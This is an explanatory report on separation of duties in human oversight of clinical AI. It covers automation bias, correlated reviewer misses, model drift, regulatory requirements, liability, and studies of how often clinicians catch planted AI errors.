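# Separation of duties in human oversight of clinical AI

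## What separation of duties means in medicine, and what AI changes

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or system can both initiate a consequential decision and be the only check on it. Businesses adopted it to prevent fraud, and computer engineers adopted it to guard against intruders. Hospitals also use it, usually without calling it that, to catch mistakes before they reach a patient.

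Separation of duties is relevant to clinical AI because hospitals now use software that proposes warnings on scans, draft replies to patients, and estimates that someone is about to develop sepsis. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from decision-makers to AI reviewers who act as the "final filter" on what the model produces. This works only if people review AI output effectively and consistently, and AHRQ warns that they do not always do so.

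### From bookkeeping to computers

Organisations divided duties in this way long before anyone wrote the rule down. Accountants began to include it in professional standards for internal control in the twentieth century. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) traces the American definitions. In 1936 the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" as the measures inside a company that protect its cash and other assets and check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. The institute's 1949 definition was much wider and included efficiency and adherence to management policy, partly because auditors could no longer afford to test every transaction. They relied instead on the company's own controls and examined whether those controls were sound. Similarly, a hospital with a busy AI system cannot recheck every output centrally, so it relies on a review step, and somebody has to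 find out whether that step works. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* still treat segregation of duties as one of the control activities that agencies must design.

Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s under the name "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident or betrayal opens it. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial data security. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their paper led to a workshop that October on integrity, the requirement that data change only in authorised ways.

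The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) gives the standard example, a purchasing system with steps for ordering, receiving and payment. A different person must sign off each step, and the company pays only for goods that one person approved and another received. According to the council, this rule stops one person from subverting the controls alone and reduces errors by having one person independently check another's work.

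Separation of duties has different requirements for preventing fraud than for preventing error, and medicine is mostly concerned with error. Two people are usually enough to prevent fraud, because they would have to conspire to defeat the control. But two honest people can make the same error without conspiring if both have seen the same misleading information.

Medicine also separates duties. A doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacist checks the prescription before dispensing it, and a nurse checks again before giving it to the patient. Many breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers assess the same mammogram and a rule settles their disagreements. Cervical screening laboratories have a second person rescreen some of the smears that the first screener passed as normal.

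### Five duties, and three things to separate

A clinical decision involves five duties. Someone originates the decision by proposing a diagnosis or an order, someone reviews the proposal against the evidence, someone approves it so that it can take effect, and someone carries it out. The fifth duty, monitoring how decisions of this kind turn out over months and years, is the easiest to leave unfilled. Originator, reviewer and approver are roles, and one person may hold several of them. Approval is usually recorded as a sign-off, in which a clinician accepts responsibility for the decision, but a sign-off does not show that anyone reviewed the proposal.

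A hospital can separate these duties by person, information or interest. Separation by person means that someone other than the originator checks the judgement. Separation by information means that the reviewer works from the source data (the images, the laboratory results, the patient) before seeing the judgement under review, and only this kind of check counts as an independent review. Separation by interest means that the reviewer gains nothing by approving the judgement.

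A clinician can have an interest in accepting AI output even when no money is involved. If she has a long queue, for example, she saves time whenever she accepts an output without reading it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight by researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law, lists productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the things that undermine oversight. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing less carefully.

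The case for separating information rests on two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, and AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workload make it worse. Anchoring is the tendency for the first judgement a person sees to influence the one they make next. An anchored clinician may still look hard for evidence, but starts from the machine's answer and tends to find what supports it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) treats both as reasons why physicians may adopt a wrong recommendation that they ought to question.

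This is why two people who see the same suggestion are not two independent checks. Some invented numbers show how much can be lost. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of a model's errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the misses are correlated, the share that gets past both reviewers is

p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each reviewer and r is the correlation between their misses. With p at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the share is 12%, three times as high. With r at 1 it is 20%, and the second reviewer contributes nothing except a salary and a second signature. An AI suggestion on both screens is one obvious source of correlation. Shared training, or a scan that is simply hard to read, is another, so hiding the suggestion lowers r without bringing it to zero.

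### One AI-flagged scan

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a patient who arrives with a possible bleed in the brain and has a CT scan of the head. An AI tool analyses the images, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the tool's output and the images and decides what to do, often within minutes. The table shows who holds each of the five duties in a department where one radiologist reads each scan.

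| Duty | Without AI | With an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Originate | The radiologist reads the images and proposes a finding | The model proposes a finding |
| Review | Nobody, unless the department arranges a second reading | The radiologist compares the flag with the images |
| Approve | The radiologist signs the report | The same radiologist signs the report |
| Carry out | The treating team acts on the report | The treating team acts on the report |
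| Monitor | The department, if it audits its reports | A safety officer, if the hospital has appointed one |

A department with single reading has no separation between originator and reviewer. Adding AI gives it two parties, a model and a person, but whether this improves oversight depends on how the radiologist works. If she reads the images before looking at the AI's flag, there are two separate judgements, and she can use each to correct the other. If the flag is already on the screen when she opens the scan, she is the tool's user, its only reviewer and the approver of the result, and the model's answer has already influenced her judgement. She is then separate from the originator but lacks independent information. Her interests may not be independent either, if the department counts how many scans she clears in an hour.

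Gaube and colleagues accept that one person can be both user and overseer. In their framework, a radiologist may rely on a diagnostic tool, override it when it is wrong, and report the pattern of errors to others. This is reasonable, since few hospitals could assign a second radiologist to oversee each one, but it assumes that someone is there to receive the report.

How hard the reviewing is depends on the kinds of error the model makes, and two measures describe these. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test correctly clears. Schlicker and colleagues, who studied AI for listening to heart sounds, described their system to physicians as 97% sensitive and 89% specific. Suppose that a haemorrhage detector had the same figures and that 100 of every 1,000 scans showed a bleed:

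| | Model flags the scan | Model clears the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed present (100) | 97 | 3 |
| No bleed (900) | 99 | 801 |

About half of the 196 flags are false alarms, so a radiologist who checks flags gets regular practice at disagreeing with the model. The model also missed three bleeds among the 804 scans it cleared, or one in 268, and a radiologist who looks closely only at flagged scans will find none of them. AHRQ uses the term automation complacency for the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially a highly reliable one. We can expect it with the cleared scans, because the model is rarely wrong about them. If the radiologist also overlooks a missed bleed, it becomes an escaped error, meaning a model error that passes review and reaches the record, the order or the patient.

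A single accuracy figure hides all this. The physicians in the heart-sound study also read that the system was 96% accurate, but a model with those two rates can reach that accuracy only where most cases are abnormal. On the 1,000 scans above, it would be right 898 times, or about 90% of the time.

### One wrong output, or a failing system

The radiologist decides whether the model is right about a particular scan. The monitoring duty is to check whether the model still works as well as it did when the hospital bought it. A model can get worse for ordinary reasons, such as a change of equipment or a different mix of patients. Engineers call this drift when it happens gradually. Software faults and cyberattacks can also make a model fail suddenly.

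Being good at judging single scans does not equip anyone to notice a model's performance drifting. In another invented example, a radiologist sees ten haemorrhages a month. If the model is 97% sensitive, she can expect it to miss about one every three months. If its sensitivity drops to 87%, she can expect slightly more than one miss a month. One miss in a month would be unremarkable in either case, and she can count only the misses she catches. If a group of hospitals pooled 300 haemorrhages a month and later established the true diagnosis for each, it would see monthly misses rise from about 9 to about 39. Pooling cases generally makes such a drop easier to detect. Schlicker and colleagues found that only 12.5% of their participants reported unprompted that a steadily worsening AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked about changes. They suggest that hospitals and developers,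 who can track shifts across many patients, may be better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

Gaube and colleagues make this division in their framework, which has three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs that can still be stopped, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. Systemic oversight uses reviews of many cases to change the system, as when a developer finds drift and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, and may fall to a hospital officer who can order that retraining.

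The layers also differ in what people can do. In the radiology example, the radiologist can override an output. A clinical safety officer uses dashboards that summarise trends to look for emerging patterns, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. If nobody in a hospital holds those other posts, a radiologist who suspects that the tool has gone wrong can override it on the scans she reads, but she can do little for the patients whose scans her colleagues are reading.

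### What would count as success

A hospital must define its reviewers' job before it can judge whether they do it. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. One requires the clinician and the AI together to perform better than the AI alone, and the other requires them to perform no worse than the clinician alone.

Which standard is harder to meet depends on how good the AI is. Suppose that unaided clinicians are right in 80% of cases, the AI in 90%, and the two together in 85%. The clinicians do better than they would unaided, but worse than the AI would alone. Now suppose that the AI has deteriorated and is right only half the time, and that the combined figure is 65%. The clinicians are correcting many of the AI's mistakes, and a hospital that compared them only with the AI would call the oversight a success, but its patients would have done better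 without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in a single experiment as their system's performance declined. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word "synergy" for cases in which human and AI together outperform either alone, which meets both standards.

For patient safety, the sensible minimum is to compare clinicians using the AI with unaided clinicians, since this rules out an arrangement that leaves patients worse off than before the AI arrived. Comparing them with the AI alone shows whether human review improves on the model's own results. Routine work may not supply the data for either comparison. A hospital can measure the AI's own performance if it stores the original outputs alongside the final diagnoses. Unaided performance is harder to measure, because once the AI's flag appears on every scan, clinicians no longer produce unaided readings. The hospital has to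 collect some before the launch or later set aside cases to be read without the AI.

Either comparison should also treat sensitivity and specificity separately. A missed haemorrhage usually does far more harm than a false alarm, and a department that looked only at overall accuracy could meet both standards by cutting false alarms while missing more haemorrhages.

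## Checking whether oversight has been designed or only assumed

Comparing clinicians who use an AI tool with unaided clinicians can take months of data, but a hospital can find out much sooner whether anyone designed the review. A hospital has designed its oversight if someone decided who checks the output and gave that person what the job requires. If it relies on a clinician to catch the model's errors but has done nothing to make this likely, it has only assumed oversight. The two are easy to confuse on paper because a policy that reads "a clinician reviews all AI output" could describe either.

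### Six questions about an existing deployment

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, want hospitals to specify who reviews an AI system's output, when, from what information, with what authority and with what record. The list should also include the time allotted for review, because a reviewer who has everything else may still be too busy to check the output. The table shows the kinds of answers to expect.

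| Question | Designed oversight | Assumed oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A named role on every shift, with a deputy | "The clinician" |
| When? | Before the output can affect the patient | At some point before the record closes |
| From what information? | The images, results or patient | The AI's own summary of them |
| With how much time? | Minutes per case, counted in the rota | Whatever is left over |
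| With what power to refuse? | The reviewer can reject the output, and care continues by a known route | The reviewer can add a comment |
| What record remains? | The output, the reviewer's judgement and the reason for any disagreement | A signature |

Whoever is judging the deployment should look for each answer in the written procedure, then ask the staff, then check the software's logs, because the three often differ. For example, the procedure for the haemorrhage detector described earlier might require a radiologist to confirm every flag before anyone acts on it. The logs might show that the software also sends each flag to the treating team's phones, and that the team usually starts work before the radiologist has opened the scan. The radiologist would still review every flag, but too late to stop the first decisions based on it.

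Staff may disagree even about who the reviewer is. An emergency doctor may believe that radiologists check the AI's flags, while the radiologists think the flags are meant for the emergency doctor. It is better to ask them separately, because in a joint meeting they would probably agree on an answer that neither had been following.

The reviewer's access to information matters most when the AI summarises or drafts. She needs the patient's record to judge whether the AI's summary is true, because from the summary alone she can judge only whether it is plausible.

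Simple arithmetic is often enough to check whether a clinician has time for oversight. Suppose a radiologist has 60 scans to read in an eight-hour shift, or eight minutes for each. If a proper reading takes seven minutes and comparing it with the AI output takes another two, the work needs nine hours. The radiologist must either leave about seven scans unread or hurry.

The most useful question about reviewers' power to refuse is when someone last rejected an output and what happened next. If nobody can remember a case, the reviewers may lack that power in practice, even if the policy grants it.

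A good record lets someone reconstruct the decision later. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical problems in that specialty, recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation whenever the output materially affects care. The review warns against indiscriminate defensive note-taking, which would take up time reviewers need for reviewing.

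Such records also allow a rough test of whether anyone is reviewing. The haemorrhage detector in the earlier example raised 99 false alarms in every 1,000 scans. If radiologists caught all of them, their reports would contradict the model's flags at least 99 times. If the department finds only 20 contradictions in those 1,000 scans, the radiologists caught at most about a fifth of the false alarms, even if all 20 contradictions were justified. The test needs to compare flags with reports, because counting clicks on an override button could miss radiologists who disagree with a flag and simply write a normal report.

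This test can expose a bad review, but it cannot certify a good one, because a department with 99 contradictions might have rejected some correct flags. The test also assumes that the model's error rates at this hospital match the published ones. It still takes few resources, and hospitals have used similar comparisons for planning. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS checklist for introducing AI grew partly out of a study of disagreements between clinicians and a fracture-detection system.

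### Four conditions for a review that works

Once a hospital knows what its oversight arrangement is, it has to judge whether the arrangement could work. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen give four conditions for workable oversight in a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's *Comment* on their paper, reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. *From model failure to system harm* lists much the same conditions as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

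A reviewer needs all four. A well-informed radiologist with plenty of time can only observe if they have no power to stop an order. Even with full power to stop it, a radiologist will rarely use that power well without knowing when the model fails.

**Knowledge.** A nominal review fails here when the hospital tells reviewers that they are responsible for the output but not where the model tends to go wrong. Sometimes the hospital doesn't know either. Liu and Liu cite a review of 1,012 summaries of AI devices published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which the average transparency score was 3.3 out of 17. They also cite another study of 903 devices, of which 505 reported a clinical performance study. Only 12 of those studies were randomised. These figures cover only public reports. Developers may have done other evaluations without publishing them, as Liu and Liu point out,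 but those are little help to reviewers who cannot see them.

Reviewers cannot detect some faults from a single case, however much they know about medicine. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives the example of an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the algorithm did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray and one score could not have discovered this.

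Reviewers also need knowledge of the patient, and the person who signs may not have it. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* examines the discharge of newborns from hospital, where the relevant knowledge is spread across bedside observation, the family, several professions and the records. If an AI drafts the discharge document, the professional who remains responsible for it may be unable to verify parts of it without finding the nurse who was at the bedside.

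The rota will show whether reviewers have enough time, but "cognitive space" also includes the ability to concentrate. A doctor who checks an alert while answering a phone call has spent time on it but may not have given it enough attention. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, lists excessive volumes of automatic recommendations among the things that make a human in the loop insufficient. A hospital that buys a second tool should therefore recalculate the time needed to review the first, because the same people may have to review both.

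**Authority.** In the neonatal study, staff who recognised, documented or escalated a problem did not necessarily gain any control over the final decision. For example, a nurse may judge a sepsis warning to be wrong but need a doctor to cancel the blood tests it triggered. Her review can still be useful if the doctor answers quickly. But if the doctor usually answers after the blood has been drawn, the hospital has assigned the review to someone who cannot stop it from being drawn.

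A reviewer may also have the authority to override an AI output but find doing so burdensome. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. To override it, the doctor must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she faces liability if the algorithm turns out to be right. A hospital can measure part of this burden by counting the steps needed to accept an output and the steps needed to reject one.

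**Ability to intervene.** A person with the authority to stop an output also needs the means to do so in time. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* states that clinicians must be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision. They cannot do so if the software sends its message before they see it, or if there is no other route for the patient.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* considers a tool that handles some prostate MRI scans without a radiologist. The tool sends uncertain scans for manual review, and its users must be able to override it and pass a case to a radiologist, for example when the image quality is poor. Both depend on a radiologist having time for the extra cases. If the hospital cut radiology sessions because it expected the tool to save work, patients whose cases are passed to a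 radiologist will face a long wait.

### What the rules require

Regulators generally agree that a human should review clinical AI, but they leave most of the details to others. *Beyond the Algorithm* quotes the World Health Organization's guidance that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". A hospital cannot tell from this principle which human should be in control of a particular overnight alert.

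Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its outputs, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026).

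These two articles cover three of the four conditions fairly well. They do not explicitly mention the reviewer's time, although a hospital could reasonably read "support" to include it. They also allow the person who uses a clinical tool to be its only reviewer. The drafters set a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, but did not extend it to medicine. For those systems, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

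Hospitals also have longer to comply than they expected. Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the date for the high-risk obligations, but the EU has since postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Until then, the existing Medical Device Regulation is a weak substitute, because its safety provisions could imply an override but it does not specifically require human oversight.

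In the United States, the possibility of human review can determine whether the FDA regulates a product. Under federal law, some decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions in January 2026. The Regulatory Review quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". A developer can meet this condition by showing the reasons for a recommendation on the screen, even if doctors at a given hospital don't have time to read them.

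European data protection law creates a similar incentive. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation protects people against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so it usually does not apply when a clinician makes the final decision. In both systems, an organisation can gain a legal advantage from having a reviewer without having to show that the reviewer catches errors.

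American states have set more exact rules for health insurers, which use AI to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

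These laws specify who does the review and, to a large extent, what information the reviewer uses. An insurer could still give its medical director hundreds of denials a day to review, because neither law sets a minimum time for each. The laws cover decisions about paying for care but not a hospital's own diagnostic AI, even though that AI may influence the same patient's treatment a week earlier.

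### Who answers for a mistake

If the rules don't specify the details, someone in the supply chain could still specify them, but each party has a reason to leave the job to the clinician.

Medical device developers must reduce a device's risks and then justify whatever risk remains. The international standard for this, ISO 14971, ranks safe design first, protective measures second, and warnings and training last. An instruction that the clinician must check every output belongs in the last group and is by far the easiest measure to add. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that relying on a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who cannot serve as a reliable failsafe.

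Hospitals make some of the important decisions themselves, often without assigning them to anyone. Liu and Liu call a consequential choice an "unclaimed decision" when nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it to the public. One example is the threshold at which a model raises an alert, which also determines how many false alarms the reviewer will face. A radiologist may therefore have to answer for the consequences of a threshold she never saw.

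Hospitals also have a financial incentive to fall into the same habit, since every minute of proper review reduces the time they hoped to save. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that monitoring after launch, equity audits and recalibration are rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory. Time for reviewing individual outputs is probably even less secure, because it is absorbed into the clinician's ordinary working day and may never have its own budget line.

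The law on who pays for an AI error remains unsettled in most places. *AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a survey by the WHO's European office, released in November 2025, in which only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for AI errors. Without such standards, the clinician who signed is the easiest person to blame.

Legal risk can also change how a clinician reviews AI output. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI tool had flagged the abnormality than if the tool had missed it too. They read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial, but a radiologist who heard of this result would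 have good reason to hesitate to reject a flag. She might order another scan for a patient who doesn't need one, and the override log would show nothing unusual.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has been trying to shift some of this burden. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 2 November on a brief in which the AMA argued that physicians, developers and healthcare organisations each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA's position is that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and the patient when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. A week later, its House of Delegates adopted a policy on liability. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will campaign for laws that protect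 physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and it wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

The AMA has an interest in the outcome, but the first of these protections would also help patients if it made doctors more willing to reject bad advice. The second would leave a large gap, because a haemorrhage detector that misses three bleeds in every hundred may be working exactly as its maker described, and a court might not call it defective. A patient whose bleed was missed could still sue the radiologist who accepted the result.

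The AMA's October framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, is a better starting point. Under the framework, as described in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, healthcare providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria come close to the four conditions for effective oversight. The framework is not binding, but a hospital that applied the criteria honestly would find it hard to blame a reviewer it had given no time, information or power.

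### How often deployments describe working oversight

Published studies rarely contain enough detail to answer the six questions. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review of 11 studies of AI in use, found that only four described any strategy for reducing risk. These strategies included automated safeguards and internal quality checks as well as human oversight, so at most four studies described human review. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, which is basic information about a reviewer.

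Nursing research has a similar gap. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, examined 28 reports, of which 13 described systems that met all their criteria for agentic behaviour. Only two of the 13 evaluated nurses working with a live system. Professionals kept decision-making authority in the patient-facing clinical workflows, but none of the 28 reports tested what happens after an AI error, such as who answers for it or how the patient obtains redress. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues add that having a professional at the end of a workflow does not show that the professional's review was informed, timely or independent.

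In March 2026, the research firm Ipsos surveyed 355 American doctors and nurses about generative AI on behalf of Wolters Kluwer Health, a company that sells clinical information products. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 27% knew of a published policy on generative AI tools at their organisation. Of that group, 22% knew of a policy that set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools, which is about 6% of everyone surveyed. Some of the others may work at places with a policy they have never read, but a review procedure is unlikely to work if the reviewers have not heard of it.

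Many hospitals also lack measurements that reviewers could use to decide what to look for. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review that emphasizes American regulation, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias.

The share of deployments with effective oversight is unknown. Researchers who set out to measure a model's accuracy may leave the review procedure out of the paper, and a careful department may never publish anything, so gaps in the literature do not show that most hospitals lack working oversight. A hospital still cannot assume that a published tool comes with a tested review procedure, and will usually have to test its own.

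### When less is enough

Many clinicians would object that they already know how to check things. They have a professional duty to the patient, they judge unreliable information every day, and nobody writes a protocol for how a doctor should read a colleague's letter. Detailed procedures also take time. A form that adds two minutes to each of 200 AI outputs a day takes almost seven hours of staff time, which may do more good spent on patients.

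This is a good argument for many low-risk tools. An AI system that suggests appointment times needs little more than a way for staff to correct it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends oversight in proportion to clinical risk, so that an audit afterwards might be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls beforehand. A rule of thumb is to ask whether somebody would notice the error during ordinary work while it was still easy to correct. A patient will notice an appointment on a day when the clinic is closed, but a missed haemorrhage may go unnoticed until the patient deteriorates.

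The argument is weaker for high-risk tools because professional duty motivates clinicians to check but doesn't give them the time to do it. Local discretion can also hide differences that matter to patients, for instance if one radiologist reads each scan before looking at the flag and a colleague looks at the flag first.

Price thinks most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate medical AI. He expects better training to solve only part of the problem, because automation bias and rushed working conditions will remain. Small and underfunded hospitals are in the worst position because they have few support staff to test an AI system and so rely more heavily on their clinicians. In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh (2026) similarly describes human-in-the-loop oversight as more symbolic reassurance than real protection.

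In the long run, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work safely with minimal clinical oversight. Experts would check random samples of their output after launch. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a viewpoint in *JAMA* that goes further, predicting that AI alone will probably do better at the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors, with or without AI. The viewpoint's authors include the chief executive of an AI healthcare company, a venture capitalist, and university researchers.

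Price's proposal would keep separation of duties but move the check from the clinician who uses the tool to people outside the clinic, who have more time and can see patterns across many patients. Evidence to support such a move is lacking today. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that, of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA up to December 2025, researchers found only three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Random samples can also fail to include a model's errors. If a model misses one bleed in every 268 scans that it clears, an expert who checks 100 of those scans at random will most likely find no misses.

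For hospitals that keep a clinician in the loop, Price makes the more modest recommendation of giving her a clear and limited role, with training and continuing support. With the haemorrhage detector, the radiologist might be responsible for reading every scan, comparing her finding with the model's and reporting disagreements. Someone else would be responsible for noticing if the model deteriorated.

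## What one clinician catches when reviewing AI advice alone

In the simplest review arrangement, one clinician sees the AI's advice and decides whether to follow it. Nobody asks her to read the case first, and nobody else reviews it. Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs she rejects, is the baseline for more elaborate arrangements, because a second reader is worth paying for only if he catches errors she would miss. Researchers can measure a catch rate only if they know which outputs are wrong, so most of them plant the errors themselves and ask clinicians to work through written cases, known as vignettes.

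### A trial of physicians trained to use AI

*Trust or Verify?*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), tested what physicians do with bad diagnostic advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The trial ran between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, and the journal *NEJM AI* published it in 2026. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

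Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult their usual reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the unedited recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Participants listed three possible diagnoses for each patient, with the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in marked the answers, so a participant could name the right disease and still lose marks for poor reasoning. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*:

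| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half of the advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are slightly larger than plain subtraction would give.

These averages cover all six patients, including the three for whom both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group scored about 62% on the three with planted errors, on either measure. The adjusted differences put that score in the mid-50s. These scores aren't exactly catch rates, because the marking gave partial credit, but they suggest that a trained physician with plenty of time still reached a good answer in somewhat more than half of the cases where the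 advice was wrong.

The catch rate among participants who read the bad advice was probably lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and its errors could not have misled the rest.

The trial had no group working without AI. The 14-point difference is therefore between physicians who got mostly good advice and physicians whose advice was wrong half the time, and some of it may be help that the second group did not get. The trial cannot show whether the second group would have done better with no AI, which is the comparison that matters most for patient safety.

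### How much experience helps

An older experiment on mammograms gives a more direct measure. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the category suggested on screen came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

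| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct category, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

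In the top row, inexperienced readers departed from about 20% of the correct suggestions and gave the correct category for about 20% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. They may therefore have followed correct and wrong suggestions about equally often, although some of their wrong ratings could also have differed from the suggestion. An auditor who finds a 20% override rate in a hospital's logs can't tell whether it reflects healthy scepticism without checking whether reviewers override wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

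Later studies, most of them small, support the finding on experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment with breast-imaging vignettes in which more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, but only 20 residents took part. Ashoo's *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

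Clinicians in that study were no better at detecting errors when the clinical stakes were higher. This is a problem for a hospital that expects its staff to skim routine outputs and focus on the dangerous ones.

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, that tested 225 physicians. They made a harmful choice in 49.4% of decisions when the advice was deliberately harmful and in 2.0% when it was not.

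### Why clinicians with AI can improve and still fall short of the AI

A hospital would not necessarily do better without the AI, because most of a good model's advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision much more likely, but incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the participants' baseline. Wrong advice can therefore lead a clinician to make a mistake she would not have made without the AI.

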